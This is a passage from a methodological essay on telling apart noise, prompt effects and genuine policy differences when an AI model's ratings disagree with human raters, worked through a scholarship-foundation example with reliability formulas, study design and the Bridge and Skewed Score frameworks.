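The definitions helped more with economic value than with grammar, perhaps because the definition of economic value included an instruction to ignore moral connotations, which nearly gives away the answer. The results still distinguish two kinds of failure. With the definition, the correlation in OLMo 3.1 32B fell from 0.89 to 0.01, as one would expect if the model had misread the question. In Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 0.89 to 0.95, so the cause was not a misunderstanding that a definition could clear up.

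In a few models, Cho and colleagues also identified a direction in the internal states that tracks moral value, and reversed it while the model was rating products. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between the ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The model evidently had better information about prices than its ordinary answers showed, and the moral content was distorting those answers. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed almost no such distortion in their ratings.

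Grammar and price hardly affected the models' moral ratings, which correlated with people's at 0.91 or higher, so the odd grammar scores are not evidence of unusual moral values. The foundation could misread scores in this way if it had a weaker model grade essays for their writing. An applicant who described a theft might lose marks for grammar, and the fitted weights would include a stable penalty that the model's moral judgments did not explain.

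### Is a stable difference an error?

Suppose the foundation has ruled out all these causes and the difference remains. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would call it stable pattern noise if it was unwanted. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that variability can be harmless or even desirable, but not in professional judgments. His example is two doctors who give different diagnoses, at least one of which must be wrong.

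The example works because there is a fact about what illness the patient has. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein take the same view of two judges who give different sentences for the same crime, but it is less obvious that one of the judges must be wrong. Even if both sentences are defensible, a defendant's years in prison shouldn't depend on which judge happens to be free that morning.

Doherty and colleagues think such differences often reflect honest disagreement, and they want people to examine them carefully before trying to remove them. They add that *Noise* has no equivalent of G, the measure of policy similarity. The book recommends a noise audit, in which several people judge the same cases independently. The audit shows how far apart their judgments are but not what each person considers important.

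Their best example is a US agency that fines trucking companies for breaking safety rules. The agency noticed that the fine for the same violation depended on the region and the investigator. In 2005 it brought together investigators from across the country to set fines for the same cases independently. They disagreed more than they had expected. A team that included one of the three researchers then estimated how much weight each investigator gave to criteria set by law, such as culpability and past conduct, and showed the investigators how those weights differed. After several rounds of discussion and a field test, the investigators agreed on a common formula, which the agency put on every investigator's laptop.

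Both sides can cite this case as support. Companies had a right to equal treatment, so the variability was unwanted, which fits the view in *Noise*. But the variability came from policies that the investigators could defend, and they needed to see the weights to settle the matter.

The fairness objection applies to the foundation only if it divides the files between its two raters, because an applicant's chances would then depend on who read the file. If the model scores everyone, all applicants face the same policy. The staff member may still think the policy is bad, but she can no longer object that it treats applicants arbitrarily.

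### Miscalibrated by what standard?

Calling the model miscalibrated presupposes a standard, and the foundation also needs a reason for accepting the one it names, because the choice can reverse the verdict. Take the earlier example in which the staff member weights need at 0.8 and grades at 0.6, while the model weights need at 0.28 and grades at 0.96. If the two cues are uncorrelated, their policies match three possible standards as follows:

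| Standard | G for the staff member | G for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who will graduate, if only grades predict it | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| A founder's instruction to help the poorest | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| The staff member's own policy | 1.00 | 0.80 |

By the first standard she is the one who is miscalibrated. By the third she can't be, because her policy is the standard.

Each of these needs a defence. Graduation is a sensible standard if the scholarships exist to produce graduates, although the foundation's records may cover only the applicants it funded. The founder's instruction has authority because donors gave money on those terms, but it may not specify how poor an applicant has to be before weak grades stop mattering. The staff member's experience, or her accountability for the decisions, might justify using her policy. A policy that several staff members worked out together, as the truck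 investigators did, would have a stronger claim than one person's habits.

The reasons also differ between the studies. A text's true author is the obvious standard for a question about authorship. Native speakers' ratings carry weight on grammar because their usage largely determines what is grammatical. Moral questions are different, since most people can be wrong about what is fair. There may still be a good reason to match the majority, such as a public body's promise that its model will reflect local opinion. In lending, repayment is a reasonable standard for predicting losses, but it doesn't settle whether a lender may use protected characteristics to predict them.

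The foundation should choose its standard before it sees which rater does better, or it may pick the standard that favours the rater it already trusts. Until it chooses, it can report that the model puts much less weight on need than the staff member does, but whether that is too little depends on what the scholarships are for.

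## How would one diagnose a disagreement from start to finish?

The foundation can test most of these explanations in a single study. It needs 160 applications, six recorded cues such as need, grades and essay length, and four staff members. Each person scores all 160 applications alone. The model scores each application ten times, twice with each of five prompt wordings, always in a fresh conversation. The foundation fits everyone's weights on 120 of the applications and holds back the other 40. A month later, each person rescores 40 of the old applications, mixed with 40 new ones on which the fitted policies predict different answers.

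| Part of the study | What it identifies | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same files for every rater | Severity, agreement and G | Differences between raters mix with differences between files |
| Several people, analysed separately | Whether the model differs from people more than they differ from each other | One person's habits pass for the human view |
| People score some files twice | ρ_H | Human noise looks like a fault in the model |
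| Two runs of each wording | The model's occasion noise | A low R could mean noise or uncaptured policy |
| Several wordings | Effects of the prompt | The quirks of one prompt look like policy |
| Recorded cues | Weights, R and G | A stable difference shows up, but not what it concerns |
| Held-out files | Whether the weights predict new scores | Weights that fit noise go unnoticed |
| New files that divide the policies | Whether different weights lead to different decisions | False agreement goes unnoticed |

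*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows why the foundation should analyse people separately. It compared one model's scores for 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The model's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did. If the two panels' scores had the same spread, the model's correlation with their average would have been about 0.41, which describes its agreement with neither panel.

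Pooling people's answers can also make a model look better than it is. A pooled answer contains less noise than one person's, so a model compared with the pool has an advantage over people compared with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that models often appeared to match or surpass people on pooled labels, but that people led on all three benchmarks once the comparison was fair.

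Researchers most often leave out the repeated human ratings. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three models all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8 percent of 2,351 comparisons, compared with the 3.5 percent expected if their disagreements had been independent. The models may share a bias, or the voters may sometimes have made odd choices that any sensible judge would reject. With only one vote per comparison, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

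Repeats matter less when people agree almost perfectly. Nine people's ratings in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.967. If their noise was independent, they could agree that closely only if their typical ρ was at least as high, so human noise could hardly explain a large disagreement with a model.

The model must also stay the same during the study. Sunkavalli checked this by having every model score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. If the foundation wants several ratings of each file, it should request each one separately. In Sunkavalli's test on six cheaper models, separate requests roughly halved the effect of one overall impression on all five ratings of an essay.

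If the raters choose between applicants instead of scoring them, the model should see each pair in both orders, and both the model and the raters should be able to declare a tie. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that one cannot tell a preference from an order effect if each pair is shown in only one order, or work out from forced choices how often a rater would have called a tie.

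### The order of analysis

The foundation should start by checking severity and spread, which requires only each rater's mean and standard deviation. If the model ranks applicants in the same order as the staff and the foundation only needs a ranking, it can stop there.

Reliability comes next, because it sets the highest agreement that noise allows. In cases A and B, agreement is 0.504 and the person's R is 0.70. If everything the weights leave unexplained is noise, the ceiling √(ρ_M·ρ_H) is 0.504 in case A and 0.63 in case B. Agreement has reached the ceiling in case A, so there is no stable difference to explain. In case B it is below the ceiling, so there must be a stable difference, though the foundation has not yet examined any cues.

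The third step is to fit the weights and check them on the held-out files. R and ρ must both describe single answers or both describe averages. In case A, averaging ten of the model's answers would raise its R from 0.72 to about 0.96, which can't be meaningfully compared with the ρ of a single answer.

G then shows whether the stable difference lies in the recorded cues. It is 1.00 in case A and 0.80 in case B, where it accounts for the whole shortfall. The foundation should also calculate the cosine, since correlated cues may make the difference look smaller than it is.

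The fifth step is to look for uncaptured policy, ρ − R². Neither case has any if the unexplained part is pure noise. But if the model in case A had a ρ of 0.95, uncaptured policy would make up 0.43 of its variance. The foundation could then average the unexplained part of the model's ten answers on each file, read the files with the largest averages and look for something they share, such as a mention of sport. Anyone who reads enough files will find some pattern, so the foundation should test the new cue on the 40 held-out files before believing it.

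The repeats also help interpret C, the correlation between two raters' leftovers. The repeatable share of a rater's leftovers is (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²). For this model it is 0.90, and for a person with a ρ of 0.78 and an R of 0.70 it is 0.57. If C between them is 0.30, correcting it for noise in the same way as agreement gives 0.30/√(0.90 × 0.57), or about 0.42. The two would share part of an unrecorded rule but differ on the rest.

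#### New files that divide the policies

The last step is to make a prediction that can fail. Suppose that in case B the person weights need at 0.8 and grades at 0.6, and the model weights them at 0.28 and 0.96. The foundation chooses 20 pairs of new applicants. In each pair, the first applicant is three standard deviations ahead on need and one and a half behind on grades. Her policy favours the first applicant, and the model's policy favours the second.

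Noise will make some of these predictions wrong. If it follows a normal curve, she should score the needier applicant higher in about 85 percent of pairs, and the model should do so in about 19 percent. A model like the one in case A, with her weights and more noise, would do so in about 86 percent. The foundation would expect the model to favour the needier applicant in about 17 of the 20 pairs if the problem is noise, and in about 4 if it is different weights. Twenty pairs would be enough to tell the two cases apart, even though they had the same agreement on the original files.

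The new files should still be believable, since raters may not apply their usual policy to odd ones.

### Averaging as a test

Averaging several of the model's answers is a quicker check. A stable share ρ of the variance stays the same in every answer, while averaging k answers divides the noise share, 1 − ρ, by k. The reliability of the average is therefore ρ/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which simplifies to the *Spearman-Brown formula*:

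ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The model's agreement with one person rises from r to r·√(ρ_k/ρ). The last column of this table shows what case A would look like if most of the model's unexplained variance came from uncaptured policy rather than noise.

| Answers averaged | Case A | Case B | Case A with a ρ_M of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
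| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| No limit | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

A large rise, as in case A, means that the model's noise was hiding much of its agreement with the person. A small rise, as in case B, rules that explanation out, but it doesn't show that the model has different weights. The last column rises just as little, even though G is 1.00 there.

Human noise can also keep agreement flat as the foundation averages more of the model's answers. A model with no noise and exactly this person's policy would have an agreement of 0.70 with her, however many answers were averaged. Averaging her scores too helps to separate these possibilities. With ten answers from the model and two scores from her, agreement would be about 0.78 in case A and 0.64 in case B.

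The test also misleads at temperature 0, where the model may repeat itself, and when wording or order affects all the answers in the same way. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) warns that a preference for the first position can still skew a majority vote over repeated trials. The foundation should therefore average over wordings and orders as well as runs.

Averaging can improve scores for reasons other than removing noise. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the average of five sampled scores correlated better with human scores than a single answer at temperature 0, the most deterministic setting, which should contain hardly any occasion noise. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) suggests that this is because taking only the most likely score often produces ties and loses slight preferences that an average keeps. To measure noise, the foundation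 should compare averages with single sampled answers, not with the answer at temperature 0.

The formula also assumes that the averaged answers are interchangeable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies it to five different models but treats the result as an upper bound, because stable differences between models don't shrink as the formula predicts. If agreement rises when the foundation averages several models, the reason may be that their different policies cancel out.

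#### Thirty answers to the same question

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested averaging in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They gave 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates, and collected 2.51 million answers. In the median model, 91 percent of the variance in error came from differences in average error between questions. All of a model's answers to a question share that average error, so averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7 percent. If the answers to each question had been scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

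Discussion among copies of a model didn't help much either. After the copies had seen each other's answers for three rounds, the spread of their answers had shrunk by 93 percent, but their shared error had barely changed. Correcting the estimates with a straight line fitted to questions with known answers removed the overall bias but not the errors on particular questions.

These questions have right answers, so the shared errors don't reflect differences in values. They still show that it would be misleading to treat the consistency of a model's answers as evidence that people should agree with it.

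### From a pattern to a remedy

More than one row of this table can apply at once. In case B, the person is noisy and the model also has different weights.

| Pattern of results | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking, different mean or spread | Severity or use of the scale | Shift or stretch the model's scores |
| Low ρ_M, high G, and averaging raises agreement | Noise in the model | Average several answers |
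| Low ρ_H, and agreement is close to its ceiling | Noise in the person | Average repeated human scores and leave the model's policy alone |
| Steady with one wording, different with another | Effect of the prompt | Average over wordings, or choose one if the weights change |
| Both reliable, low G, and the new files divide them | Different weights | Decide whose weights to use, then change the other rater's |
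| Both reliable, high G, but low corrected agreement | Different uncaptured policies | Find the missing cue or rule and refit |
| High G, low cosine, and the new files divide them | False agreement | Settle the policy before the mix of applicants changes |
| The staff form camps, and the model sides with one or falls between them | Disagreement among people | Settle the staff's policy first |
| The gap closes after a definition or missing fact | Different understanding or knowledge | Correct the instructions or the file |

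If the weights differ, the foundation could train a model on its staff's decisions or state its policy in the prompt, which brought most models closer to the human rights court. In case B, giving the model the person's weights without adding noise would raise their agreement from 0.504 to 0.63, while averaging the model's answers could not raise it above 0.56. Giving the model the person's weights would do nothing in case A. After either remedy, the foundation should repeat the test on new files, because changing the prompt may alter the model's consistency as well as its weights.

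### Bridge: modelling the gap

The steps above estimate one quantity at a time. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimate several together. Their framework, Bridge, assumes that every case has a hidden score for how much people like it, Z_H, and that the model's hidden score is:

Z_M = β·Z_H + γ₁·X₁ + γ₂·X₂ + …

Each X is a measured feature, such as length. A positive γ means that the model favours the feature more than people do, and a negative γ means that it favours it less. Cutoffs then turn hidden scores into ratings. If c_j is the boundary above rating j, the chance of a rating of j or lower is:

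P(rating ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c_j − Z))

People and the model have separate cutoffs, so Bridge can represent severity and uneven use of the scale.

Z_M and Z_H cannot be observed, but Maia Polo and colleagues recover Z_M from the probabilities the model gives to the possible ratings. They read these probabilities directly or, for models that reason before answering, estimate them from 50 answers per case. They then rearrange the equation to Z_H = (Z_M − γ₁·X₁ − γ₂·X₂ − …)/β and choose the values of β and the γs that best predict the human ratings.

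They tried this with six models on two datasets, one with 2,780 rated responses and one with 5,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. With only 20 to 320 human ratings and no features, the corrected scores matched human ratings better than the raw scores did. Adding features showed that all six models favoured long answers less than people did. In the chatbot comparisons, the models also favoured creative answers less and bold text more than people did.

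#### What the equation leaves out

The equation has no term for anything that affects the model but isn't among the features. This can create a gap where none exists. Suppose people and the model both reward quality and length equally, but the model also responds to something nobody measured. If all three are uncorrelated and vary equally, then

- Z_H = quality + length
- Z_M = quality + length + something else

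The researcher has Z_M and length, and the best prediction of Z_H from them is 0.5·Z_M + 0.5·length. Bridge would express this as a β of 2 and a γ of −1 for length, which would imply that the model undervalues length even though both raters give it the same weight.

This could account for part of the finding about long answers, which contradicts earlier reports that models favor long answers too much. In the chatbot comparisons, the gap for length varied almost fourfold between models, but it was always about 1.5 to 1.7 times the gap for creativity. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that similar training gave the models similar biases. But the same pattern would appear if the gaps mostly reflected qualities that people reward but the models' scores don't capture.

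Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that omitted features can distort the estimates. They also tested whether Bridge could detect a bias they had added. When they subtracted a feature directly from a model's hidden score, that feature's γ fell by exactly 1, as the algebra requires. In a more realistic test, they told GPT-4o-mini to mark down answers with headers. The γ for headers fell from −0.36 to −1.01, but the γ for lists fell much further, from −0.17 to −3.06. Either the model had applied the instruction too broadly or Bridge could not separate the two features.

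Bridge also gives each case a single human score, so it counts stable differences between people as noise. It would suit a foundation with one agreed policy and few human ratings better than one whose staff fall into groups with different views.

### The AI Security Institute's framework

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, keep the raters separate. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, turn hidden scores into ratings with the same cutoff formula, but build the hidden score from parts. Without a term for which model wrote the answer being graded, which the foundation doesn't need, their equation is:

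Z = average + rater + case + rater × case

This resembles the sum in generalizability theory, with noise entering through the cutoffs. The raters belong to two groups, people and models, and each rater's severity comes from a normal distribution with its group's mean and spread. The framework can therefore estimate whether models as a group are stricter than people. It also pulls an extreme estimate based on few ratings towards the rest of the group.

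The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a rough prior assumption about each effect and returns a range of plausible values for it. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* recommends this approach for evaluations with limited or noisy data.

Dubois and colleagues use simulated data to show how the framework works, so their results are not evidence of how real models behave. In one example, Krippendorff's α is below zero, which suggests that people and models hardly agree. Dubois and colleagues then remove each rater's estimated severity, simulate the ratings again and recalculate α. It rises substantially, so most of the disagreement came from severity.

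If α had stayed low, however, noise would have been only one possible reason. In the example, the raters grade many different answers to each of four questions, but each answer only once, so a rater's repeatable reaction to a particular answer can't be separated from occasion noise. The foundation therefore needs its repeated scores whichever framework it uses.

The framework assumes one set of cutoffs for all raters, so a rater who saves the top scores for a few exceptional applicants would not fit it well. It can, however, give each rater different weights. Dubois and colleagues let each rater respond differently to length, and the foundation could do the same for need, grades and the other cues. This would apply policy capturing to all the raters at once, and the foundation could calculate G from the results.

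### How many cases and repeats?

Estimating the weights takes the most cases. With six uncorrelated cues and an R of 0.70, 120 files give each of the person's weights a standard error of about 0.07. Even if the model had the same policy and the foundation knew the model's weights exactly, error in estimating the person's weights would reduce G to about 0.97, so a G of 0.80 would clearly suggest that the policies differ. With 30 files, identical policies would typically give a G of about 0.89, and 0.80 would be only weak evidence of a difference.

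The averaging test needs a similar number of files. With 160, an agreement of 0.67 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.75, which just excludes the 0.55 expected in case B. With 30, the interval runs from 0.41 to 0.83.

With 40 repeated files, an estimated ρ_H of 0.78 would be consistent with a true value between 0.62 and 0.88. That range is still wide, but much narrower than the usual four or five files would give. The 40 held-out files are similarly limited, because a true R of 0.70 could easily be measured as anything from 0.50 to 0.83. They are enough to detect a policy that mostly fits noise, but not one whose fit is slightly overstated.

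Searching many features for gaps takes far more data. When Maia Polo and colleagues reran Bridge on half of each dataset, it found 60 percent of the gaps it had detected with all the rated responses and 46 percent of those it had detected with all the chatbot comparisons. With a tenth of the data, the figures fell to 14 and 8 percent.

The model needs relatively few repeats, because each further answer adds less than the one before. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 takes nine answers in case A and three in case B, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. *RAR^2* (2026), which used repeated judgments to train models, reports that going from five judgments to seven, a 40 percent increase, changed performance by at most 0.54 percent.

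The number of raters needed depends on the question. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated choosing between a model that reproduced human ratings and one with 30 percent of its ratings altered. For measures that compare the whole spread of opinion, 1,000 ratings could be enough, with 100 people rating just ten conversations. But ten cases would be too few to estimate six weights. A foundation therefore needs many people to learn how the public would judge its applicants, but to understand its own staff it needs each of them to rate many files.

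Ratings by the same person are also not independent. In a simulation based on social media comments, Pandita and colleagues needed 500 ratings to detect the difference in accuracy when they ignored who gave each rating, and 2,500 when they kept each batch of comments with the people who rated it. The foundation's four staff members would produce 640 scores in the first round, but any conclusions about staff in general would still be based on a sample of four people.
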